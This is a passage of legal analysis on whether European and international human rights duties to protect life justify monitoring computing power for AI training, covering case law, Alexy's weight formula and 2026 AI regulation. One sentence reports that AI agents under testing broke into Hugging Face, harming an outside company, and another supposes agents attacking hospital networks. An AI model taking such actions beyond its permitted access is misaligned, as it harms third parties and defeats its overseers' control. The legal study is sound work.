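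AI can arguably be distinguished from greenhouse gas emissions. The Court noted that emissions come from ordinary activities everywhere, not just from dangerous ones at particular sites, and that their effects are diffuse and hard to trace. It expressly left open cases of more localised cross-border environmental harm. A large training run happens in identifiable buildings, and investigators might trace a disaster to one model. This partly answers the Court's concern about an unlimited duty. But the people whom that model endangered could still be anywhere, and the developer's home state would lack the control over them that the Court requires.

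Each European state owes the duty to people on its own territory, even when a danger begins elsewhere. In *Duarte Agostinho* the Court repeated that every state has its own share of responsibility for climate change, whatever other states do. By analogy, a resident of France could complain that France had done too little about a dangerous American model sold there. France could restrict the model's sale or regulate data centres on French soil, but it could not send inspectors to a training run in Texas. A European duty would therefore affect the release and use of foreign models more than how companies build them.

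German constitutional law goes further, but only under strict conditions. American forces use a satellite relay station at Ramstein Air Base in Germany to steer armed drones in other countries. They told the German defence ministry about the station before building it, and Germany didn't object. In August 2012 an American drone killed relatives of several Yemenis in their home village. The Yemenis later asked the German courts to make the government stop such use of the base. One court ordered the government to satisfy itself that the strikes complied with international law, but a higher court reversed that order.

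On 15 July 2025, in a case brought by Yemenis over US drone missions via Ramstein, the Federal Constitutional Court held that Germany has a general mandate to protect basic human rights even in matters with a foreign element, and that its constitutional duty to protect life is not limited to Germans or residents. Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) ("Not a matter for the executive") notes that the court had never before accepted such a duty where both the victims and the danger were abroad. The official headnotes, reproduced in Frau and Brunner's *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (2026), set two conditions for the general mandate to become a specific duty. Germany must have made a specific contribution of some weight, and there must be a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate the rules of humanitarian or human rights law that protect life. In judging this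 danger, the court gives considerable weight to the German government's legal view, as long as that view is defensible. Reuters' *Germany's top court dismisses complaint against U.S. drone missions via Ramstein* (2025) reported that the Yemenis lost because these conditions were not met.

The Ramstein test fits an AI case fairly well if a foreign army runs targeting software in a German data centre and uses it to kill civilians unlawfully, because the case would concern both Germany's contribution and the other state's violations. It fits poorly if a private company loses control of a model by accident, because there may be no violation by a foreign state. *Neubauer* is more relevant to a private danger that begins in Germany and harms people abroad, and the judges in that case left open whether Germany owed a duty to the complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal.

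The test has also been hard to use. A man from Gaza whose wife and baby daughter had died in Israeli attacks challenged German export licences for tank parts. The Federal Constitutional Court found his complaint inadmissible and did not decide whether Germany owed him protection. Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* (2026), which draws on the experience of the organisation that supported his case, objects that the court treated the existence of export laws as proof that they worked. Although this is one side's account, a foreign complainant would probably face the same obstacle in an AI case, since Germany could point to the EU's AI Act as its framework of protection.

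### Duties for harm across borders

Other international bodies have taken a broader view. In a 2017 advisory opinion requested by Colombia, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that people abroad come within a state's jurisdiction when an activity on its territory causes a violation of their rights. Jurisdiction depends on the state's control over the activity, not over the victims. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child later followed this approach. The European Court of Human Rights considered both bodies' views in *Duarte Agostinho* but said they relied on a notion of jurisdiction that its own case law did not recognise.

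Druzin and colleagues rely on the 2017 opinion to argue that a state must address threats to life abroad from AI developed on its territory. They say the principle "clearly" covers any threat to life. The opinion's reasoning partly supports them, because a state can control a laboratory as well as it can a factory. But the court was asked about environmental damage, and its disagreement with the European Court of Human Rights makes "clearly" too strong.

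In a 2025 opinion on the climate emergency, the Inter-American Court derived a right to a healthy climate from the right to a healthy environment and called on states to exercise heightened diligence, including when they regulate companies. It also held that the prohibition on causing irreversible damage to the climate and the environment is a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart. That norm protects the natural systems that sustain life, so it would cover a rogue AI system only if the system damaged them.

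Both opinions interpret the American Convention on Human Rights, among other instruments. The United States signed the convention in 1977 but never ratified it, and it has not accepted the court's jurisdiction. As a result, the human rights court most willing to hold a state responsible for harm that starts on its territory has no power over the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based.

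The International Court of Justice's climate opinion of July 2025 has a wider reach because it rests partly on customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a particular treaty. The judges unanimously held that states must use due diligence and cooperate to prevent significant harm to the climate system. A state can breach the duty of due diligence by failing to regulate private companies. The standard is stringent and depends on the state's means and the available science. The court also considered human rights but did not settle how far human rights treaties protect people in other countries.

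The duty to prevent harm in that opinion concerns the environment, but its roots are broader. The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known of the mines and gave no warning. The court referred to every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Because that case did not concern the environment, a state that knew a company on its territory was about to release a model capable of attacking foreign hospitals could not dismiss the principle as environmental law.

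That is probably the strongest legal basis for a duty across borders to act on AI. But it requires knowledge, which again raises the difficulty of proving a risk before anything has happened. The 2001 articles on preventing harm from hazardous activities, prepared by the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts rules of international law, cover only harm through an activity's *physical* consequences. A pathogen would qualify once someone had made it, but lawyers could dispute at length whether software does. States owe this duty to each other, so a government could raise it in diplomacy or before an international court, but a private person could not. The United States also withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

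### Who could complain in Strasbourg

A person who brings a complaint under the European Convention must be a victim, which normally means that the act or omission affects her directly. She cannot challenge a policy on behalf of the public. Direct effect is hard to show when a danger has not yet done any harm. In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), residents near a nuclear power station wanted a court to review the renewal of its licence. The European Court of Human Rights held that the right to a court did not apply because they had not shown that the plant exposed them personally to a serious, specific and imminent danger.

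*KlimaSeniorinnen* set a test for individuals in climate cases that is at least as strict. The applicant must be highly exposed to the effects of climate change and have a pressing need for individual protection because the state has not taken adequate measures. Four elderly women did not meet this test, although they described how heatwaves affected their health.

An ordinary citizen who feared AI catastrophe would have a weak case, because nothing would distinguish her from anybody else. The number of people in danger would not itself defeat her claim, since *Cannavacciuolo* covered a whole region. But officials there had listed the polluted municipalities, and no comparable list identifies the people most at risk from AI. A patient would have a better case if AI agents had already attacked the network of the hospital she depended on. National courts may also be more generous. The German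 decision on secret software flaws allowed people to complain about a danger they shared with nearly every other computer user, although those complainants failed for other reasons.

The Swiss women's association won where its individual members failed. Under *KlimaSeniorinnen*, an association may bring a climate case if it is lawfully established, if its statutes commit it to defending the human rights of its members or other affected people, and if it is genuinely qualified and representative. It need not show that any of those people would count as victims themselves. The same thing happened in *Greenpeace Nordic*, where the Court accepted the organisations and turned away the individuals. (The German court does the reverse. In *Neubauer* it heard the individuals and rejected two environmental associations.)

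An organisation that campaigns on AI safety very likely could not use this rule, although some of the reasons for it would apply. The judges observed that climate change is complex, that associations may be the only practical way for people to defend their interests, and that those who will suffer most have no say in today's decisions. But they presented the rule as a response to the special features of climate change. They also relied on environmental treaties that give associations a role, and no equivalent treaties exist for AI. In *Cannavacciuolo*, a year later, the Court declined to extend the rule to associations that complained about toxic waste, which is closer to climate change than AI is.

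A campaign group could reply that residents near the waste could sue for themselves, whereas nobody could complain about a danger spread evenly over everyone. The argument has force, but the applicants in *Duarte Agostinho* also said they had no other effective remedy against the foreign states, and the Court did not relax its rules on jurisdiction for them. The more realistic course is to begin in a national court with wider rules on standing. If that court refused to hear the case, the applicant could at least complain to Strasbourg about access to justice, one of the points on which the Swiss association won.

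### The Council of Europe's treaty on AI

The Council of Europe, to which the Strasbourg court belongs, has also written a treaty on AI. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it that day. A state that signs the treaty does not have to carry it out unless it also ratifies it, and the treaty takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It did not have enough ratifications by the middle of 2025.

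The treaty requires states to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, and to consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. These rules apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, a state may either apply the treaty's rules or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the treaty's purpose. A government must address the risks that private developers create, but it can do so through guidance or voluntary schemes and still claim to comply.

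The treaty also has wide exemptions. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although other international law still binds them there, and it does not cover national defence at all. It exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The testing that led to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might therefore be covered, because the agents harmed an outside company before any release. A training run without such effects would normally stay exempt.

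Druzin and colleagues criticise the treaty for not specifically addressing existential risk. Enforcement is also weak, because the treaty creates no court and no right of individual complaint, and leaves supervision to national bodies and a conference of the member states. It could still matter indirectly, because the Strasbourg judges sometimes interpret the European Convention in the light of other treaties. A government accused of failing to supervise AI training would then cite the research exemption as evidence that European states had not agreed on such a duty.

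## What the duty changes in the proportionality test

A government can defend a monitoring law by citing public safety alone. Citing its duty to protect life as well helps its case only if the duty adds something to the public safety argument.

The duty to protect life adds little when a court examines a measure's aim and suitability. It matters more when the court asks whether the state needed to act, and it can be decisive when a measure is moderately intrusive. Of the three main cases in which the duty influenced the court's reasoning, only one was decided entirely on that basis.

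### Aim and suitability

In *Vavřička*, the compulsory vaccination case, the legitimate aim did not depend on the duty. The Czech government told the European Court of Human Rights that there was no real dispute about the aim, which was to protect public health and the rights of others. It relied on its positive obligations only to argue that compulsory vaccination was necessary. Stoyanova points out in *Positive Obligations as Coercive ‘Rights’ and Compulsory Vaccination* (2026) that the judges also mentioned the obligations under necessity and not under legitimate aim.

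The duty can matter at this stage for a few German rights. The Basic Law protects freedom of research without saying when the state may restrict it, so German judges allow restrictions only for the sake of something else the constitution protects. If an AI laboratory relied on this freedom to resist a reporting rule, the government would need a constitutional reason for the rule, and it could cite its duty to protect life.

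A duty to protect life cannot make a useless measure suitable. If identity checks did nothing to stop dangerous training runs, they would fail the suitability stage however great the danger, and they would not fulfil the duty either. Courts give the state some leeway when it cannot yet know whether a measure will work, but they do so because the facts are uncertain, not because the state has a duty. The weak reading of precaution gives a government much the same leeway without obliging it to act.

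### When doing nothing is unlawful

The simplest argument that a measure is unnecessary is that the state should have left things as they were. A positive obligation can take away the state's option to do so, as it did in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of K.U. v. Finland* (2008).

In March 1999 somebody placed an advertisement on an internet dating site in the name of a twelve-year-old boy. It gave his age, described his appearance, linked to a web page with his picture and claimed he wanted an intimate relationship with a boy his age or older. The boy found out when a man emailed him and offered to meet.

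The boy's father asked the police to find out who had written the advertisement. The man who had answered it could be traced through his email address, but the service provider refused to name the customer behind the internet address, because Finnish law protected the confidentiality of telecommunications. The police could obtain such data only when investigating certain offences, and malicious misrepresentation, the offence in this case, was not one of them. A Helsinki court therefore refused the police's request in January 2001, and an appeal failed.

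Finnish law gave the boy some protection, since the advertisement was a crime and the provider could be liable for damages. His lawyers replied that a random chance of getting money from a third party was not enough, and that the law protected the criminal.

JURIST's *Europe court finds Finland violated human rights convention* (2008) reports that the judges unanimously found a violation of Article 8. They thought the Finnish legislature should already have seen the need for rules that reconciled confidentiality with protecting victims. Human Rights House's *Violation of the right to respect for private and family life* adds that Finland had put confidentiality ahead of the boy's physical and moral welfare.

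This result depended entirely on the duty. No official had written the advertisement or helped to spread it, so without a positive obligation Finland would not have breached the Convention. If Finland had passed a disclosure law in time and an internet user had challenged it as unnecessary, the government could have answered that having no such law would itself breach the Convention.

The state's duty to protect life is a reason to reject doing nothing as an alternative to monitoring. This argument helps the state more at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, where a state could hardly offer better proof of a pressing social need than a duty to act. It adds less in German courts, which ask whether an alternative would work equally well, because doing nothing hardly ever meets that test anyway.

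But *K.U.* ruled out only one option. Finland could still decide which offences to cover, who should authorise disclosure and what evidence to demand. Under an act in force since January 2004, a court may order the release of a sender's identity if there are reasonable grounds to believe that publishing the message was a crime. A judge makes the order after the message is published, and it covers only that message. A state that went much further could not defend every extra power by citing *K.U.*, since a milder law would also have fulfilled the duty.

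Supporters of identity checks could extend the argument to require companies to collect customers' names, because a company cannot disclose a name it never learned. In *K.U.* the provider apparently had the information, so the judges did not have to decide whether a state must make companies collect it. The EU's Court of Justice later cited the case in *La Quadrature du Net* but held that positive obligations could not justify storing traffic and location data on nearly everyone.

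### A right on each side of the balance

When a state can show that it is protecting somebody's rights, a court weighs one right against another and often allows the state a wider margin of appreciation. *Vavřička* seems to be an example.

According to Völkerrechtsblog, the judges decided that the margin was wide before they reached the positive obligation, which makes the duty look less important. The idea of protection still influenced the margin, because the judges relied on social solidarity and a duty to protect the health of all members of society, especially the most vulnerable, as well as on the lack of agreement among European states.

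The mildness of the Czech law also helped. The authorities could fine a parent only once, and only as a last resort. The families proposed the still milder measure of keeping unvaccinated children out of nursery school only during an outbreak or when one threatened. They also pointed out that nursery staff did not have to prove they were vaccinated to be hired. The government answered that the staff were almost certainly vaccinated anyway, because the law applied to all residents.

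Protecting others does not fully explain the Court's decision. Mr Vavřička had refused to have his children vaccinated against polio, hepatitis B and tetanus. Tetanus does not spread from person to person, so vaccinating them against it could not protect their classmates. The state may have owed a duty to the children themselves, but that is a different argument from solidarity with the vulnerable. Strasbourg Observers calls the reasoning "confused, or even sloppy" because the Court did not clearly separate the interests of parents from those of children.

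The duty therefore explains only a small part of the result in *Vavřička*. The margin of appreciation was wide, there was a scientific consensus and the fine was small, so the Court would very probably have reached the same result if it had mentioned only public health.

Stoyanova goes further and argues that no positive obligation was at stake. In her account, a positive obligation must correspond to an individual's right. The operational duty therefore requires an immediate risk to a particular person, and the framework duty requires a gap in the law that is causally linked to harm a particular person suffered. The Court considered neither requirement. She concludes that it treated a general interest in public health as an individual right, which made coercion look more legitimate than it otherwise would.

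Her best argument reverses the case. Suppose other parents at the nursery school had complained that the state had failed to protect their children's lives by not compelling these families to vaccinate. It is hard to believe they would have won. Even if the state owed their children some duty, it could have fulfilled that duty in other ways, so the duty did not require this measure.

The argument about identifiable victims is less convincing. *Mastromatteo* and *Cannavacciuolo* show that a state can owe protection to people whom nobody could have named in advance. If a child with a weak immune system had caught measles because the state had no adequate vaccination policy, she might well have had a complaint. The state must have its laws in place before a child is infected, so it is odd to say that its duty begins only then. A fairer criticism is that the Court mentioned a real duty without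 saying how much it required, and so gave no reason to put much weight on it.

Stoyanova also shows that the Court's later practice is uneven. The judges referred again to the duty to protect life in *Pasquinelli and Others v. San Marino* (2024), which concerned health workers and COVID-19 vaccination, and in *Bielau v. Austria* (2024), which concerned a doctor whom the authorities disciplined for claiming online that vaccines generally do not work. But in *M.A. and Others v. France* (2024), which concerned a law against buying sex, they cited *Vavřička* on the margin of appreciation and left out the competing obligation.

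Stoyanova's most telling example for AI is *Centrum för Rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), a case about bulk interception of communications. Sweden invoked its positive obligations to defend the system, but the Court did not address that argument in its reasoning. Stoyanova suggests that the silence may amount to a rejection. It may equally mean that the judges thought national security was enough. Either way, a government cannot cite the case as authority that the duty supports surveillance.

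### The German ruling on contact restrictions

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021) is the most useful of the three cases for AI, because the judges had to decide how a duty to protect life works when the science is incomplete.

A law of April 2021 imposed restrictions on any city or district where the seven-day total of new coronavirus infections exceeded 100 per 100,000 residents for three days in a row. Members of a household could then meet only one other person at a time, not counting that person's children under fourteen. People had to stay indoors between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., except for work, emergencies and similar reasons. The law expired at the end of June, and in November the court rejected every complaint against it.

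The court accepted that parliament had acted to fulfil its duty to protect life and health. It then asked whether parliament had a sound basis for thinking there was a danger. When a measure seriously restricts people's rights, the state may not simply resolve factual uncertainty against them. But where scientific knowledge is tentative and the need for protection is urgent, a "tenable assessment" of the available evidence is enough. The judges reasoned that when very important interests conflict and nobody can be certain of the facts, the elected legislature should decide.

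The duty of protection only partly explains the lenient standard in that passage, which a government defending an AI law would like to rely on. The court referred to the duty when it discussed whether the danger was real. But when it repeated the same standard for suitability and necessity, it required only that the state was protecting important constitutional interests. It also described life, health and a working hospital system as exceptionally significant interests of the common good. Parliament seems to have been given leeway because these interests were so important, and a court could recognise that importance without finding that parliament had been obliged to act.

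The evidence of danger was also strong. On the day the law was passed, German hospitals had 5,049 COVID-19 patients in intensive care, and 111 such patients had died since the day before. One study found a death rate of 30% or more among patients who needed intensive care. Only 6.9% of the population had received two doses of a vaccine. The experts the court consulted agreed that fewer contacts would mean fewer infections, but they were unsure where and when most people caught the virus and how much each restriction contributed. The evidence for a loss of control over AI is much weaker.

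At the necessity stage, the judges required opponents' alternatives to be clearly as effective in every respect. Masks and ventilation did not qualify because they reduce the risk from a meeting but do not remove it. Stricter workplace rules did not qualify either, because they would have moved the burden to other people. A customer who objected to identity checks might get the same answer if she proposed that developers spend more on security instead.

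The court gave weight to the fact that the law applied for a short time and only where infections were high. It also counted in the law's favour that the government could relax the rules for people who had recovered or been vaccinated, which it did within about two weeks. But the judges warned that the longer a measure rests on an uncertain prediction, the less parliament may rely on that prediction if it could have found out more. The ruling would therefore provide less support each year for an AI monitoring law with no end date and no plan for testing whether it works.

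The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte objects that the court stressed parliament's latitude at virtually every point. The group says judges had used this hands-off review before, but it had a much stronger effect here because so many things seem justifiable in a pandemic. The same worry applies to AI, because many responses to a danger will look tenable if nobody can measure it well.

### The corridor between too much and too little

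German lawyers often picture the legislature's room for choice as a corridor, with the prohibition of excessive interference as its upper limit and the prohibition of insufficient protection as its lower one. The duty to protect creates the lower limit without removing the upper one, as the judgment on hijacked aircraft shows. It can raise the upper limit somewhat, by giving more weight to the state's side when a court balances the interests. The corridor is usually wide because the court reviews claims of insufficient protection leniently. For AI, it could contain both a law requiring reports of large training runs and one relying on voluntary testing backed by liability for accidents.

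The lower limit has mattered in practice, and its history explains why people distrust it. In the 1975 case that established the duty to protect, the court struck down a law that allowed abortion in the first twelve weeks. It held that the state had to protect the unborn child, in principle even by criminal punishment. Two dissenting judges objected that the majority was turning rights that protect people from the state into a reason for the state to punish them. In 1993 the court again struck down parts of an abortion law, but accepted that parliament could protect the unborn child through compulsory counselling and leave early abortions unpunished. The court had accepted a different way of fulfilling the same duty, which supports Stoyanova's point that a duty rarely requires one particular measure.

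The corridor between the two limits exists because the constitution fixes only a minimum of protection, and parliament may aim higher. A stricter measure is then necessary for the higher aim, even though the constitution would have allowed parliament to settle for less. Some scholars have doubted that the corridor exists, including Karl-Eberhard Hain, who argued in 1993 that the two limits meet. On his argument, if a measure is the mildest one that protects people adequately, anything stricter is excessive and anything weaker is insufficient, so parliament has no choice left. This would follow if the constitution fixed exactly how much protection people must have, rather than a minimum.

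Parliament chooses between measures that protect enough without interfering too much, because voters can remove it. The European Court of Human Rights' margin of appreciation has a similar effect. Neither doctrine lets a security agency choose for itself, so an official cannot rely on parliament's discretion to inspect customers' files if parliament never gave her that power.

### Alexy's weight formula

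Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, has expressed the balancing stage as a formula:

W = (I1 × W1 × R1) / (I2 × W2 × R2)

The top line stands for the interest the state wants to protect, here people's lives, and the bottom line for the right the measure restricts, here privacy.

*I* stands for intensity, which is how seriously the measure interferes with privacy, or how much protection of life people would lose without the measure. Alexy scores both as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4).

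*W1* and *W2* are the abstract weights of life and privacy, meaning how important each is in general, before anyone looks at the facts. They use the same scale.

*R* is the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side. An assumption scores 1 if it is reliable, 1/2 if it is plausible and 1/4 if it is merely not evidently false.

*W*, on the left, is the result. If it is above 1, the protection of life prevails and the measure passes. If it is below 1, privacy prevails and the measure fails. If it is exactly 1, the two sides are equal and the constitution leaves the choice to the legislature.

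The following scores are only an illustration, and no court has assigned them. They assume that an AI catastrophe would be as serious as the scale allows, that life has the highest abstract weight and privacy a moderate one, and that the evidence of danger is weak. The effect on privacy scores 1 for reliability because the state knows it will collect the information.

| Measure | Protection of life | Effect on privacy | Result |
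|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 2: passes |
| Inspection of use | 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4 | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 0.5: fails |
| Inspection of use, with better evidence of danger | 4 × 4 × 1/2 = 8 | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 1: parliament chooses |
| Identity checks that barely lower the risk | 1 × 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.5: fails |

The same danger justifies identity checks but not inspection, because inspection is much more intrusive. To justify inspection, the government needs better evidence. Citing the duty again would not help, because the duty has no bearing on *R1*. However grave its duty to protect life, a state can still have poor grounds for thinking that a particular danger exists.

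The last row shows how a government can lose even with a mild measure. The score of 4 for protection assumes that identity checks would make a serious difference. If dangerous customers could easily evade the checks, people would lose little protection without them, and *I1* would fall to 1. The score depends on how much a measure reduces the danger, so a measure should not get a 4 just because it is aimed at a catastrophe.

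The duty can affect *W1*. Suppose a court gives public safety, as a general interest, an abstract weight of 2 and the right to life a weight of 4. Suppose also that the state proposes a moderately intrusive measure, such as identity checks combined with lasting records of how much computing each customer uses. Its effect on privacy is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. If the state can rely only on public safety, its side scores 4 × 2 × 1/4 = 2, and the measure fails. If it can rely on the right to life, its side scores 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4, which equals the effect on privacy, so parliament may choose whether to adopt the measure.

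With the same weights, light identity checks pass and inspection fails whether or not the court counts the duty. The duty changes the outcome only for measures of medium severity, and not even then if the court already gives public safety a weight of 4 because lives depend on it. Stoyanova and the judges in *Vavřička* disagree partly about this weight. She fears that a state can gain extra weight for a general interest merely by describing it as somebody's right.

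The German pandemic ruling fits the formula fairly well. The contact restrictions were a serious interference, so on the same weights they would score 4 × 2 × 1 = 8. If the evidence of danger was at least plausible, the protection of life would score 8 or more, and parliament's law would stand. The judges reached the same result without the formula, by calling parliament's decision tenable.

### Whether the numbers are arbitrary

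Many lawyers distrust this kind of arithmetic. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to balancing in general because he thought it had no rational standards, so judges weigh interests arbitrarily or out of habit. Numbers might make this worse, because a weight of 2 for privacy looks like a measurement but is a personal judgement that nobody can check by observation.

Alexy replies that the numbers only stand for judgements that lawyers already make and can defend with reasons. One of his examples is a German decision on tobacco health warnings. Requiring a warning interferes lightly with a manufacturer's freedom to do business, banning all tobacco products would interfere seriously, and smoking is a serious danger to health. Few people would call those ratings arbitrary. Someone who disagrees has to argue about the rating. The formula shows which rating is in dispute, but Alexy does not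 claim that it produces the ratings.

His reply is convincing about the order of the ratings, since almost anyone would agree that reading a customer's files is more intrusive than asking for her name. It is less convincing about the distances between the ratings. Alexy doubles the score at each step because he thinks a right becomes increasingly hard to override as the interference grows. If the scale ran 1, 2, 3 instead, identity checks would still pass, with protection scoring 2.25 against 2, and inspection would still fail, with 2.25 against 6. But with better evidence, protection would score 4.5 against 6, so inspection would fail instead of tying, as it does on Alexy's scale. A court should therefore trust the comparison between the two measures more than any result close to 1.

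The scale also handles catastrophe poorly because it stops at 4. An accident that kills ten people and a disaster that kills ten million could both count as serious. Someone who thinks AI might end human life will want a longer scale, and Alexy allows finer ones. But if mass death scored 16, inspection of everyone's files would pass at 16 against 8 with no better evidence than before, unless the court also allowed reliability to fall below 1/4. Whoever predicted the largest disaster would then win, a result the judges in the collider case refused to accept.

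## Whether the duty supports monitoring of computing power

The state's duty to protect life rarely requires a particular method. No court has said that it requires monitoring computing power, and governments have other tools for addressing the risk of an AI catastrophe. The duty therefore supports a monitoring measure only if it makes a catastrophe less likely and a less intrusive measure would not work as well.

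The answer may differ for identity checks, compulsory reporting and inspection of how computing power is used. It also depends on what the law already requires, since a government will struggle to justify a new intrusion that duplicates an existing rule.

### The law at the end of 2026

The EU already has a version of measure (b), compulsory reporting. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the calculations that chips perform. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation, and the Commission may classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

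The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Publishing the model under an open licence does not by itself remove these duties, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) ("The European AI law enters the test of practical enforcement") points out. The EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems in July 2026, but the duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

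The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, independent evaluations and how developers monitor models already on the market. Another set, on copyright and training data, went to more than thirty companies. Arab 48 instead links the figure of thirty to safety and security, which makes the safety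 inquiry look broader than it may have been.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of the new powers. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

All of this concerns developers and their models. The Act does not require cloud companies to verify who rents their machines, so the EU has no equivalent of measure (a), identity checks. The Act also largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer that trained a model only for its own research might never have to report it.

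The United States has fewer such rules than the European Union. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyber attacks. The rule was still a proposal at the end of 2025. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location. That would help officials find smuggled chips, but they still wouldn't learn from it who rents a chip or what it computes.

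American states have gone further. California's law, in force since January 2026, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of these developers must publish safety plans. Developers must report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The Illinois law of 2026 also addresses developers. These states use computing power to decide which companies to regulate, and they do not require anyone to monitor cloud customers.

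The United Kingdom has no statute on any of the three measures. A member of Parliament has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Mondaq describes as the latest in a series of private members' bills on AI development. Such bills rarely become law without the government's support.

### Whether voluntary promises are enough

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court.

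An American judge would not ask whether the accord fulfils a duty to protect life, because the Constitution imposes no general duty of that kind. A European government would find a similar agreement harder to defend, because *Öneryıldız* calls for rules that oblige everyone concerned to take practical measures, and a company that may withdraw from a promise has no such obligation. The Court also faulted Turkey for supervising binding rules poorly, so it would probably expect more than promises once it had accepted that an activity was dangerous.

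Voluntary arrangements still provide some protection. An external auditor may find a fault that a government inspector would miss, and a court would consider the agreement together with criminal law, liability for accidents and any other protections for the public. That combination might survive a challenge in Germany, where a complainant must show that the protection is completely inadequate or falls significantly short. It would be much less convincing if a company had broken its promise and the government had done nothing.

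The EU makes better use of voluntary commitments. Experts wrote a code of practice for general-purpose models, and Arab 48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. A developer that declines to follow the code must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

### How much computing power reveals about danger

A threshold based on computing power is useful only if dangerous models tend to need a lot of it. This is less true every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer calculations. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At the eight-month rate, a capability that required 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold,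 would require about an eighth as many two years later, so a developer could build an equally capable model without reaching the threshold.

Open models are a further problem for monitoring computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best models anyone can download trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Someone who wants to misuse a downloaded model only has to run or adapt it, which takes far less computing power than training it and may be possible on machines the person already owns. In that case, neither a reporting rule nor an identity check at a cloud company would reveal anything.

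The most capable new models still come from very large training runs. Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the first stage of training takes thousands of specialised chips working together for months. A few companies in the United States and allied countries design nearly all of the best chips, and one Taiwanese company dominates their manufacture. Using older chips can cost tens to thousands of times more. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified just over thirty models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from about a dozen developers, which is few enough that a small public authority could keep track of them.

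A threshold is therefore better at identifying the first model with a dangerous capability than at stopping later copies. Early identification is still useful, because officials who learn that a large model can find flaws in hospital software may have a few months to get the flaws repaired before an open model can do the same. A government could support its rule with evidence if it defended the rule as an early warning, but its opponents could point to the open models if it claimed that the rule would keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands.

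Lowering the threshold as methods improve would cover more of the later models, but also many more developers with harmless projects. Llerena recommends tiering regulation by risk to spare minor uses of AI needless intrusion. A government could follow that advice by asking for only a short notice at the lower level and reserving tests and audits for the largest training runs.

### Identity checks after *Breyer*

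The nearest precedent for measure (a) is *Breyer v. Germany*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2020. Since 2004, German law had required phone companies to record the name, address and date of birth of every customer, including people who bought prepaid SIM cards and never received a bill. Patrick and Jonas Breyer, who campaigned against the retention of phone data, complained that this interfered with their private life. The Court ruled against them by six votes to one.

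The applicants had argued that nobody had shown that SIM card registration reduced crime, and that a criminal could give a false name or use a stolen, second-hand or foreign card. The European Court of Human Rights answered that a rule can be useful even if some people get round it, and that registration makes investigations much simpler and faster. This reasoning would help a government defend identity checks on customers who rent computing power, even though the checks would miss those who rent machines abroad. The government would have to prove only that the checks help, not that they stop every dangerous customer.

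The judges also thought the intrusion was "of a rather limited nature". The records did not show whom a customer had called, when or from where, and nobody could use them to build a profile of her personality or track her movements. Only fifteen of the thirty-four European states surveyed required such records for prepaid cards, and this lack of agreement gave Germany more discretion.

The safeguards mattered too. Companies had to delete the records at the end of the year after a contract ended. An authority could get a name only if one law allowed the release of the data and another allowed the authority to request it, an arrangement Germany's constitutional judges had compared to a double door. The system logged every automated search, and independent data protection authorities could check the log. A law on cloud customers could include all of these safeguards.

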